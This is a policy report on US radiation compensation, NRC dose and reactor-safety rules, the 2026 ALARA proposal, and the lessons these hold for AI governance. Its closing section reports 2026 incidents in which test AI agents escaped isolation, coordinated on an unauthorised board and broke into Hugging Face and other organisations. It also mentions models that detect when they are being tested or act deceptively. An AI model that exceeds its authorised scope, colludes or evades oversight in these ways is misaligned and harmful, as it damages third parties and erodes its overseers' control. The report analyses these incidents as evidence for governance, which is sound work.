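Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) in 1990. Its current text (U.S. Congress, *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, 2025) includes an apology "on behalf of the Nation" and describes the payments as "partial restitution" for burdens that exposed people bore for the whole country. It says that fallout "is presumed to have generated an excess of cancers".

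According to the Justice Department's programme page, *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2014), claimants do not have to prove that radiation caused their illness. Someone qualifies if they lived in a listed place for a set time and later developed a listed disease. Officials must resolve reasonable doubt in the claimant's favour and pay within six weeks of approval. Anyone who accepts the money gives up other claims against the government and its contractors over the same exposure.

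The law at first paid $50,000 to downwinders, $75,000 to people who took part in tests and $100,000 to miners. The larger sum for miners matched the stronger evidence of harm to them, but they had to show a high cumulative exposure to radon, often from poor records, and smokers had to show even more. Congress eased this requirement in 2000. Even so, officials approved only 62% of the miners' claims they decided under the old law, against 84% of downwinders' claims and 59% of claims from people who took part in tests, according to the Justice Department's *Awards to Date 08/28/2026* (2026). Miners thus found it harder to get paid than downwinders, despite the stronger evidence of harm, because past radon exposure is harder to prove than a past address.

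### The lapse of 2024 and the renewal of 2025

RECA lapsed in June 2024 (Exchange Monitor, *Sen. Hawley praises online portal for RECA claims*, 2026). The Senate had voted to expand it, but Republican leaders in the House would not hold a vote because of the cost, according to Kimball (*Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*, 2025). For more than a year, sick people could not file new claims.

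Congress revived the programme in the tax and spending law of 4 July 2025, which passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was a key swing vote, and many of his constituents lived near waste from the uranium that St Louis factories processed for the first bombs. The law made four main changes:

1. Downwinders and people who took part in tests now get $100,000.
2. The downwind area covers all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico, along with parts of Arizona and Nevada. Claimants must have spent a year there between 21 January 1951 and 6 November 1962, or the whole period from 30 June to 31 July 1962. For New Mexico, the year can fall any time from 24 September 1944.
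3. Uranium workers qualify if they worked in the industry up to the end of 1990, where the old limit was 1971. The law also added core drillers, clean-up workers and kidney disease.
4. People who spent at least two years after January 1949 in certain ZIP codes near nuclear waste in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky or Alaska can claim $50,000, or their unreimbursed medical costs if these are higher. If the patient has died, the surviving spouse or children get $25,000.

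The payments do not rise with inflation, and consumer prices are now about two and a half times their 1990 level. A downwinder's original $50,000 would be worth roughly $120,000 today, so the new payment is still slightly lower in real terms. A miner's $100,000 has not changed, so it has lost about 60% of its value.

### Claims and costs

| Date | Claims filed under the 2025 law | Approved | Awarded |
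|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 7,085 | 1,008 | $76 million |
| 28 August 2026 | 51,709 | 9,750 | $681 million |
| 17 November 2026 | over 67,000 | over 14,000 | over $1 billion |

The first row comes from the Justice Department's *Awards to Date 12/31/2025* (2025) and the last from a Justice Department press release (2026). By August officials had denied only 46 claims. That low number may make the programme look better than it is, since the simplest claims are usually the quickest to decide.

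Between late August and mid-November, the department approved about 52 claims a day. At that pace, the roughly 53,000 undecided claims would take until late 2029 to clear, even if nobody filed another. But filing closes on 31 December 2027, and the fund ends a year later. According to the Congressional Research Service, claims are approved automatically if officials have not decided them within 12 months of receiving all the documents. Officials may therefore have to choose between hiring more staff and paying claims that nobody has checked.

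Uranium workers had filed only 1,530 of the claims by late August, or 3%. The advocacy group Cold War Patriots (2026) had expected thousands and suggested that low public awareness partly explained the shortfall. Many of the earlier miners had already received their payment or had died, and most of the newly eligible ones worked after the government began to limit radon.

Cost was the main objection to widening the law, and published estimates differ greatly. Kimball reports that the Congressional Budget Office put the 2025 changes at $7.7 billion in total. Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) gives the office's estimate as $49.5 billion between 2025 and 2029, and $147.1 billion over ten years for an earlier, broader bill. Awards have averaged about $70,000, so $7.7 billion would pay for 110,000 of them and $49.5 billion for about 700,000. The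 number of claims so far is much closer to 110,000.

Since 1990 the programme has awarded about $3.7 billion. The Brookings Institution estimated that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, so compensation has added less than a tenth of 1%. Even the weakest claims look affordable by the government's own standards. If only 2% of veterans' leukaemias came from the tests, paying $100,000 to every veteran with leukaemia would cost $5 million for each case the tests caused, less than half what the Department of Transportation would spend to prevent one death.

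### Who is still left out

The 2025 boundaries are hard to defend on scientific grounds. Most of Las Vegas lies outside the downwind area, although it is much nearer the test site than northern Idaho. Kidney cancer counts for uranium workers and for people near waste, but not for downwinders. Tina Cordova, who founded a group for people affected by Trinity, told Lohmann (2026) that her sister and brother have kidney and skin cancer and that neither qualifies. People near waste sites can claim for leukaemia only if their exposure began after the age of 20, which excludes anyone who grew up there, even though radiation is more likely to cause leukaemia in children.

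The law also omits people near weapons plants in Ohio, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington State. The Hanford plant in Washington released large amounts of iodine-131, but a study of 3,440 people who had lived near it as children found no link between their doses and thyroid disease. That finding might justify excluding them, but atomic veterans qualify even though studies of them also found little evidence of harm.

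Some of those who do qualify want help other than money, such as cancer treatment closer to home. Native people had received more than $370 million by July 2024, about 13% of all payments. But Maggie Billman, whose father mined uranium, told Native News Online that cancer treatment can be a three-hour drive from Navajo homes. RECA covers medical care only for some claimants near waste sites, though uranium workers can get it through a related programme.

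James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate, introduced a bill on 17 August 2026 to widen the law again, with two Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors (AIP, *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill would raise all payments to $150,000, extend the deadlines by 15 years and add Guam, Colorado, Montana and the rest of Arizona and Nevada, according to a summary from Moylan's office (*Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026*, 2026). It would also let new groups petition for inclusion. Claimants could use sworn statements where government records are missing (Exchange Monitor, *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program*, 2026). Paying $150,000 on each of the 67,000 claims already filed would cost about $10 billion, not counting claims from newly added places.

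Opening the list to petitions would make evidence matter more, and the evidence is often poor. CBS News' *Colorado Congresswoman introduces legislation to update Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2026) describes a breast cancer survivor who has collected and mapped about 225 reports of the disease in young women near Rocky Flats, a former plutonium plant outside Denver. Her map cannot show whether the rate is unusual, because people report more cases when someone asks for them. She has asked for a formal study, which would help more than another list of ZIP codes.

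### The Marshall Islands

The United States also carried out 67 tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. The 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini covered Rongelap atoll in fallout, and the Americans took about two days to move the islanders. Most of the Rongelap children who were under ten at the time later developed thyroid disease. The NCI estimated in 2010 that fallout would account for 55% of cancers among the 82 people most heavily exposed, but 1.6% of cancers across the islands as a whole.

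In 1986 the United States settled all claims from its nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands with a $150 million fund. A tribunal set up under the settlement then awarded more than $2 billion for illness and ruined land, and the fund ran out. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) excludes claims that the settlement covers. The evidence for the Rongelap islanders' claims is much stronger than the evidence for most claims that RECA pays, but the islanders have no vote in Congress.

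### What presuming the cause can and cannot do

Compensation is fast once a presumption exists. The downwinders' lawsuit took about eight years and won them no money, while RECA paid its first thousand claims under the 2025 law within six months. The programme for nuclear weapons workers falls between the two. It reconstructs many claimants' doses and pays if radiation could, on a generous reading, have been as likely as not to cause the cancer. This targets money better, but dose reconstruction can take years, and Congress had to add a presumption for workers whose records were too poor.

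A presumption that work caused an illness works badly if the party that pays can keep contesting claims. In 2018 Washington State told its agencies to presume that work at Hanford had caused certain illnesses. ProPublica's *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick* found that workers filed 102 new claims from 2023 onwards and that the federal Department of Energy recommended approving none. The state approved 75%, and the department appealed all but seven of those approvals. RECA avoids this problem because the Justice Department decides the claims and the government has already accepted responsibility.

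Delay did more harm than the boundaries. Congress compensated miners 40 years after the Public Health Service began to study them, and New Mexico's downwinders 80 years after Trinity. Someone who was 20 at the time of that test would have been nearly 100 before they could claim. Short deadlines are a second problem. Representative Gabe Vasquez of New Mexico told Lohmann that the rush to file had led to "rampant fraud", with people charging for help that claimants may not need.

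Secrecy caused much of the delay, because people cannot sue or lobby over an exposure they do not know about. It also caused some of the illness. Even if deterrence justified testing, it did not require officials to leave the mines unventilated or to reassure parents about milk. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so less than 1% remains after two months. If families in St George had switched to powdered milk after each test, they would have avoided most of the thyroid dose without any halt to testing.

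## Everyday radiation and reactor accidents in one set of rules

The Atomic Energy Commission made America's bombs, promoted nuclear power and judged whether both were safe. This arrangement protected downwinders and uranium miners poorly. In 1975 a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over regulating the safety of civilian reactors and of most radioactive materials in hospitals and industry. It has to limit both the small doses that workers and neighbours receive every year and the chance of an accident that could contaminate a whole region.

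### Everyday doses

The NRC's rules for routine doses start from the linear no-threshold model (LNT), in which cancer risk is proportional to dose. International bodies estimate roughly a 0.05% chance of fatal cancer for each rem, the American unit of dose. Natural sources give the average American about 0.3 rem a year. Under LNT, expected deaths depend only on the total dose, so the estimate is about five deaths whether 10,000 people receive one rem each or 1,000 people receive ten.

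The estimate comes mainly from survivors of the atomic bombings, whose cancer rates rose in proportion to dose above about 10 rem. Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, according to figures the NRC cites. To detect an increase of 0.05 percentage points with the usual margin of two standard errors, researchers would have to follow about five million people who had received one rem, and five million who had not, until they died. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that two large studies of radiation workers have so far found a linear link between dose and some cancers even at low doses.

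The NRC limits workers to 5 rem a year and members of the public to 0.1 rem. Since LNT implies that doses below these limits still cause some cancers, the agency also requires companies and hospitals to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). To help them decide what is reasonable, it values each rem that one person avoids at $5,200. A $50,000 shield that spares ten workers one rem each costs $5,000 per rem, just under that value. If it spares them half a rem each, it costs $10,000 per rem, well over it. At a 0.05% risk of death per rem, $5,200 per rem equals $10.4 million per expected death, close to the Department of Transportation's $11.8 million.

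### Counting the ways a reactor can fail

Regulators cannot wait for enough reactor disasters to learn how often they happen, so they use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines failure rates that engineers can observe, such as those of pumps and generators. An event tree starts with a mishap and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor loses its grid connection once every 25 years. It then needs one of two diesel generators to cool the fuel, and each fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, crews have a 90% chance of restoring power before the fuel melts. If it melts, the containment building has a 90% chance of holding.

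| What happens after the grid fails | Chance per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 1 in 25 | Safe |
| Both fail, power returns in time | 1 in 69,000 | Safe |
| Both fail, power returns too late, containment holds | 1 in 690,000 | Melted core, small release |
| Both fail, power returns too late, containment fails | 1 in 6.3 million | Melted core, large release |

If the two generators fail independently, the chance of a melted core is 0.04 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 625,000 a year. But if one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, the chance is nearly six times higher. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the generators.

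The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, was the first to apply this method to whole power reactors. It put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year and found that most meltdowns would kill few people. Its summary claimed that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, partly because data were scarce and the study had handled common-cause failures and human error poorly. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the core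 melted. The study's ranking of dangers was more useful than its probabilities, because it had ranked small leaks and human mistakes above the giant pipe break that regulators had concentrated on.

Five large power reactors at three plants have since melted down, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the rate the study estimated, or one per 6,700 if Fukushima's three meltdowns count as one accident. The comparison is rough because the study covered two American plants and Chernobyl's design was far less safe.

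### The 1986 safety goals

In 1986 the NRC set goals for how much risk a nuclear plant may add for people living nearby. For the average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of accidental death from other causes. For the average person within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from other causes. The table applies these goals to American death rates in 2023.

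| Cause of death | Deaths per 100,000 people | 0.1% of that rate | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 67 | 0.067 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Cancer | 183 | 0.18 | 1 in 550,000 |

If 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, the second goal allows about one extra cancer death every five and a half years, a period in which roughly 1,000 of them would die of cancer from other causes.

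A goal tied to background risk loosens when the background gets worse. Accidents killed about 40 Americans per 100,000 in 1986, and the rate has risen since then, mostly because of drug overdoses. In practice the NRC avoids this problem by using fixed figures of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer. It also uses a simpler benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. If each of the roughly 95 American reactors only just met that benchmark, the country could expect about one damaged core a century.

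The goals cover only deaths near the plant and leave out lost land, evacuation, sabotage and accidents in the wider fuel industry. An accident that permanently displaced 100,000 people but killed no one would not count against either limit. The goals also average risk over individuals, so they treat a plant near a city of millions the same as one in a desert.

The everyday limits are much looser than the goals. Under LNT, someone who received the public limit of 0.1 rem every year would have a yearly risk of fatal cancer of about 5 in 100,000, or about 27 times the cancer goal. The limit applies to the most exposed person and the goal to an average, so both can be met, but only if most neighbours receive far less than the limit.

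### Who pays after an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with some of the losses that the safety goals omit. It provides money in three steps:

1. Each plant carries $500 million of private insurance.
2. If that runs out, every reactor operator in the country pays up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments, wherever the accident happened. This brings the total to about $16 billion.
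3. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do.

Because companies share the cost of one another's accidents, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the Act's insurance paid living expenses to families who had left the area. After a serious accident, operators give up most legal defences, so victims need not prove negligence. They would still have to prove that radiation caused their illness, which most downwinders could not do.

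In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of Fukushima at ¥21.5 trillion, about $190 billion at the time and nearly 12 times the American pool. Critics call the cap a subsidy because companies do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that no insurer would sell unlimited cover. Both are right, and the arrangement leaves taxpayers or victims to bear the most extreme losses.

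### Fukushima and the reactors that closed

The UN's scientific committee on radiation has found no harm to Fukushima residents' health that it can attribute to radiation, and expects none large enough to detect. But about 160,000 people left their homes. More than 50 hospital and nursing home patients died during or soon after the first hurried transfers. Fukushima prefecture has recorded over 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths, in which officials judged that hardship, stress or interrupted care played a part.

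The nuclear accident did not cause all of these deaths, since some of those people were fleeing the tsunami. But Iwate and Miyagi, where the tsunami killed far more people, recorded only about 470 and 930 disaster-related deaths, so the nuclear evacuation probably caused many of Fukushima's. In 2012, John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson applied LNT to the fallout and estimated 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range of 15 to 1,100. The evacuation may have killed more people than the radiation, though it also prevented some radiation exposure, and officials had to order it before they knew how large the release would be. They could still have kept frail patients indoors until ambulances and medical staff were ready.

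Japan then gradually shut all its reactors and burned more imported fuel. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts, depending largely on how much each had relied on nuclear power. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

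That extrapolation is uncertain, because smaller towns may heat their homes differently. Fuel costs also rose for other reasons, and the government was urging people to save electricity. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka linked those campaigns to extra deaths in hot weather, when people used less air conditioning. On the other hand, the price study left out deaths from the additional air pollution. It also didn't weigh the risk of running the reactors before anyone had checked their defences against earthquakes and tsunamis, a risk that would have justified at least a temporary shutdown.

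Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to estimate how each power station would have run without the closures, and found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost power. Their 2019 draft estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The version published in 2022 put the total cost at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from those deaths.

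Avoiding accidents would justify that cost only if accidents were much more likely than they have been in the past. If an accident like Fukushima costs about €170 billion, each of the eight reactors would need to have a yearly chance of such an accident of between one in 450 and one in 170. The historical rate of meltdowns is one in 4,000 per reactor per year. However, the wind blew most of Fukushima's fallout out to sea, and a similar release in crowded Germany could cost several times more. Critics add that the phase-out may have sped up investment in wind and solar power, an effect that an estimate based on existing power stations cannot include.

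### Deaths per unit of electricity

Researchers often compare energy sources by deaths per terawatt-hour, enough electricity for about 95,000 American homes for a year.

| Source and assumptions | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal in Europe, 2007 estimate | 25 |
| Coal in the United States, 2020 | 2 |
| Nuclear, with about 430 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,300 from Fukushima | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, with 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.6 |

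The first row comes from Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson. The second is Lucas Henneman and colleagues' estimate of 1,600 deaths from American coal plants in 2020, divided by the electricity those plants produced. Filters and plant closures had cut annual deaths from over 40,000 two decades earlier. The third row is close to the figure published by the website Our World in Data. The last uses a high estimate of eventual cancer deaths, made by applying LNT to tiny doses across large populations.

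Nuclear power does better than coal in every comparison, by a factor of about three to 800. We can learn little from an average over past accidents about one worse than Chernobyl. Accidents would have had to kill about 200,000 people to make nuclear power as deadly as American coal was in 2020. The coal figures, like the nuclear ones, depend on extrapolation, in their case to low concentrations of soot. Someone who rejects one extrapolation should explain why they accept the other.

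### The proposal to drop ALARA

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations to support a plan to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. The order claimed that LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis" (Zhang 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*) and told the agency to consider fixed limits instead. The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors and some that contractors run, dropped ALARA that year without a public rulemaking. The NRC published its own proposal on 15 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August.

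The NRC kept the linear no-threshold (LNT) model because it found no scientific consensus on a safe dose and no suitable alternative. It cited a 2020 analysis concluding that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, far below the 5 rem that workers may receive. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, expect keeping LNT to help the rule survive in court, since the agency had reviewed the model and rejected petitions against it in 2021.

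The proposal also keeps the basic dose limits but replaces ALARA with a "graded approach", in which duties increase at set doses. Employers would still have to train workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who may receive more than 0.5 rem. Below 5 rem, they could decline further protection that costs more than about $5,200 per rem avoided. Some workers could receive up to 10 rem in one year if they stayed within 25 rem over five years. The constraint on radioactive emissions would rise from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. The agency estimates this would raise the chance of a fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04% to 0.09%.

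The proposal also covers accidents. When the NRC reviews the consequences of the accidents that a plant must be able to withstand, it would apply a 10-rem criterion instead of standards such as "well within" or a "small fraction of" a limit.

Supporters say that the "reasonably" in ALARA is no longer observed in practice. The NRC argues that inspectors and companies came to treat any available reduction as compulsory, and that companies often spend well above the agency's own dollar value for each rem avoided. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, said in Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* that the standard was "too loosey-goosey". Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compared it to a law that sets a speed limit and then tells people to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. The comparison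 partly weakens his case, since many American states do require drivers to go below the limit when conditions make that speed unsafe.

Critics object that the NRC still assumes every dose carries some risk but has dropped the conclusion that follows from it. On that assumption, a company that stays just under the limit is still causing cancers it could cheaply prevent. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, says in its *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that the rule would expose people to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money". He also told WBAA, in *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (2026), that states which license radioactive materials themselves could not set stricter rules. In the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming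 and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), former EPA staff call for the NRC to redo the changes entirely or abandon them.

The limits alone give weak protection. Under LNT, each year at the workers' limit of 5 rem adds about a one in 400 chance of fatal cancer, while accidents kill about one American worker in 30,000 each year. The NRC says it set that limit in 1991 so that workers' risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. The risks are comparable only if most workers stay far below the limit, and ALARA is one reason they do.

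The NRC replies that existing companies may keep their current programmes. In that case the savings will be small. The agency estimates about $10.5 million a year for industry and regulators together. At $5,200 per rem, an extra 2,000 rem a year across the workforce would cancel those savings. That would average 0.02 rem each for 100,000 workers and cause about one expected death a year. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, made a similar point to Nuclear News, adding that workers might demand higher pay if their doses rose even slightly. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University, who favours the graded approach, criticised the proposal for setting no lifetime limit and doubted that it would remove subjectivity.

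The best argument for the change is that it could speed up the building of new reactors, which would save lives if they replaced coal. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so one that replaced American coal at its 2020 death rate would save about 16 lives a year, far more than would be lost to the extra 2,000 rem. Nieh told reporters that clearer rules would help companies build smaller reactors faster (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). But the NRC has not shown that ALARA stopped anyone from building a reactor, and new plants may serve extra demand from data centres without closing any coal plants.

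Even some advocates of nuclear power have reservations about the rule. McGuire, of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, supports keeping LNT but has concerns about other parts of it. Breakthrough Institute's *Why Modernization of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Radiation Protection Framework Requires Coordination* calls the review of ALARA legitimate but recommends that the NRC coordinate it with other federal law. Federal policy on low doses is already inconsistent. The EPA has stopped putting a dollar value on the health gains from cutting soot, while the NRC proposes to rely more heavily on a dollar value per rem, although the NRC's evidence at low doses is at least as thin as the EPA's.

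The president's order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the revised rules, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The NRC published a final rule on licensing hearings on 3 November, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). On 17 November it published another that narrows the work of its independent committee on reactor safety. The committee will no longer review the agency's safety research every three years. That rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The NRC does not appear to have issued a final radiation rule by late November. Until it does, the companies and hospitals it licenses must still follow ALARA.

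## Which of these practices carry over to AI

The NRC can assign a dollar value to a rem of radiation exposure because it has decades of dose records and a rough estimate of how many deaths a rem causes. AI regulators have no comparable records or estimate. Before they borrow a practice from climate, health or nuclear policy, they need to know which conditions made it work there and whether AI meets them.

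### The dispute over analogies

AI researchers have borrowed heavily from the nuclear field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Some study the failed American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and others study arms treaties, nuclear inspectors or the safety rules for power stations. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow kind of military hardware, which states controlled from the start, while private companies build most AI and people use it throughout the economy.

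Hatz thinks the comparison is useful anyway, because many researchers use nuclear policy to describe rivalry between states, to learn what failed, or to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously, rather than as a template. For example, Toby Ord found that Soviet spies defeated even the Manhattan Project's secrecy. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system, since secrecy would buy them little time. However, the review's method favours a positive verdict. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so a researcher who simply dismissed the comparison was unlikely to be among the 43.

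Other objections apply to the health and climate analogies too. AI has no accident frequencies and no dose-response curve. Testers can measure some failure rates. Attacks on widely used coding agents have succeeded up to 84% of the time, and chatbots that people consult about their mental health gave harmful responses in 9% of interactions, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). But these rates may not hold outside tests, because some models can detect when they are being tested, and nobody has a curve that relates such failures to the likelihood of a catastrophe.

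AI also changes within months, whereas a reactor runs for decades on much the same design. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A failure rate measured on one model may be wrong for its successor.

AI also spreads as software. A company that releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot withdraw them or see what people do with them. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium, and several researchers in Hatz's review propose tracking the specialised chips used to train large models, since few firms make them. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and tracking them does not control a model that someone has already copied.

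Finally, an AI catastrophe may have little to do with today's harms. Bias in a hiring tool is almost no evidence of whether a future system would escape human control. There is some evidence that small faults are linked to larger ones. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) cites research in which models that produced insecure code also tended to give malicious advice and act deceptively on unrelated matters. This suggests that one fault can appear across many areas of a model's behavior, but not that it would grow into a catastrophe.

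*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) answers the critics by comparing AI with nuclear power stations instead of weapons. This addresses the objection that AI companies are nothing like a state arsenal, but not the objection about physical limits, because a reactor, like a weapon, cannot be copied the way software can.

Lessons about how people behave may carry over better than technical rules. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, describes how advocates let people come to see the 1.5°C target as a point beyond which all was lost. When 2024 became the first full year above it, they had to explain that this wasn't so. The essay compares this with arguments over the date when AI will match human abilities, and suggests looking for preparations that would help whichever forecast is right. It also concedes that the problems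 differ. AI has far fewer producers than carbon dioxide, which may make it easier to control, but the case for restraint is harder to make because people claim AI will cure cancer, which nobody claimed of fossil fuels.

Two other proposals avoid relying on a single analogy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes governing most uses with familiar tools such as standards and liability, and keeping a separate "tail-risk playbook" of capability thresholds, staged release, kill switches and international coordination for extreme ones. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos, one each from people who fear extinction, people who want to speed AI up, and critics of its present harms. It finds that each camp treats the future as more or less settled unless its own remedy prevails, and recommends that policy respond to observed results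 instead. That is good advice for hiring software, but a catastrophe may produce no results to observe until it is too late, so Makrehchi's tail-risk playbook seems necessary.

### The 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

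Anthropic disclosed similar failures the same month. Since April, its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that staff had configured wrongly, and one model had created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents are present harms. The victims had to deal with the intrusions, and a person who broke into the same systems without permission could be prosecuted. But the two disclosures cover only four organisations, and the toll is far smaller than that of AI-enabled fraud or sexual deepfakes.

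Incidents like the Hugging Face attack are more important as evidence about the tail. For agents to cause a catastrophe, they would have to adopt harmful means, escape confinement, probably work together, and then do enormous damage before anyone stopped them. The attack shows that the early steps can happen together, but it is almost no evidence about the last one. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked, so it does not look like a bid for power. It does fit Brauner and Chan's claim that companies cannot yet reliably make AI systems do what the companies intend.

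*Notes from the other existential risk* records that some people played the attack down because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the agents' guardrails for the test. That is a fair point about products that customers use, but it is less reassuring about internal use, because engineers at the companies run their most capable systems without guardrails too. A year earlier, Kierans and three colleagues, including Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, had warned that regulators cannot see such internal use.

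The incidents should raise estimates of tail risk by an amount that depends on how many tests the companies had run. Suppose that agents break out either once in 1,000 tests or once in 100,000. If a company had run 10,000 tests, at least one breakout was almost certain at the higher rate and had about a 10% chance at the lower one, so a breakout favours the higher rate by about ten to one. If it had run a million tests, a breakout was almost certain at either rate, so seeing one does not help distinguish them. Incident reports would be much more useful if they included the number of tests.

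According to the essay, shocks like this probably don't lead to new rules on their own. It uses the writer Roman Krznaric's idea that rapid change needs a crisis, a movement and ready-made ideas, and argues that AI safety has no broad movement. OpenAI did pause some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After Three Mile Island, reactor companies went further and began inspecting one another, but they already had a regulator and shared the cost of one another's accidents.

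### Fixed budget shares

The Green Climate Fund can split its money evenly between adaptation and mitigation because one board controls it and counts it all in grant equivalents. Nobody has that control over spending on AI, most of which comes from private companies.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed in a 2024 *Science* article that companies and public funders devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. This would protect funding for safety work as a whole, but would not settle how to divide it between present harms and catastrophic risks.

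OpenAI tried something similar. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the promised amount. OpenAI had already disbanded the team. A company can break a commitment it sets for itself, and outsiders have no accounts to check whether it has.

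Public bodies can change course just as easily. Oldenburg and Papyshev praise the UK's AI Security Institute for covering both catastrophic risks and near-term harms, including bias. But when the government gave the institute that name in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still works on some present harms, since it gained a criminal misuse team that covers AI-made images of child abuse. A fixed share for bias work might have protected it, but officials could have relabelled other projects to fill that share, as aid donors do with climate adaptation.

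A fixed share is most promising in a new fund with its own board. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI to help countries that lack computing power and skills. Its founders could set a fixed share from the start, when no recipient would lose existing funding.

### Institutions that work every day and in emergencies

A tuberculosis laboratory is ready for an outbreak because its staff work every week with the machines they would need in one. The closest equivalent in AI is an incident-reporting system, provided that the same channel picks up both everyday failures and signs of something worse.

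Computer security meets that condition. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The alarm came from a victim defending itself against ordinary intruders. Reports of biased software are less likely to give such a warning.

Several systems for reporting AI incidents exist or are planned. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep incident databases. The EU will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but it has postponed its rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

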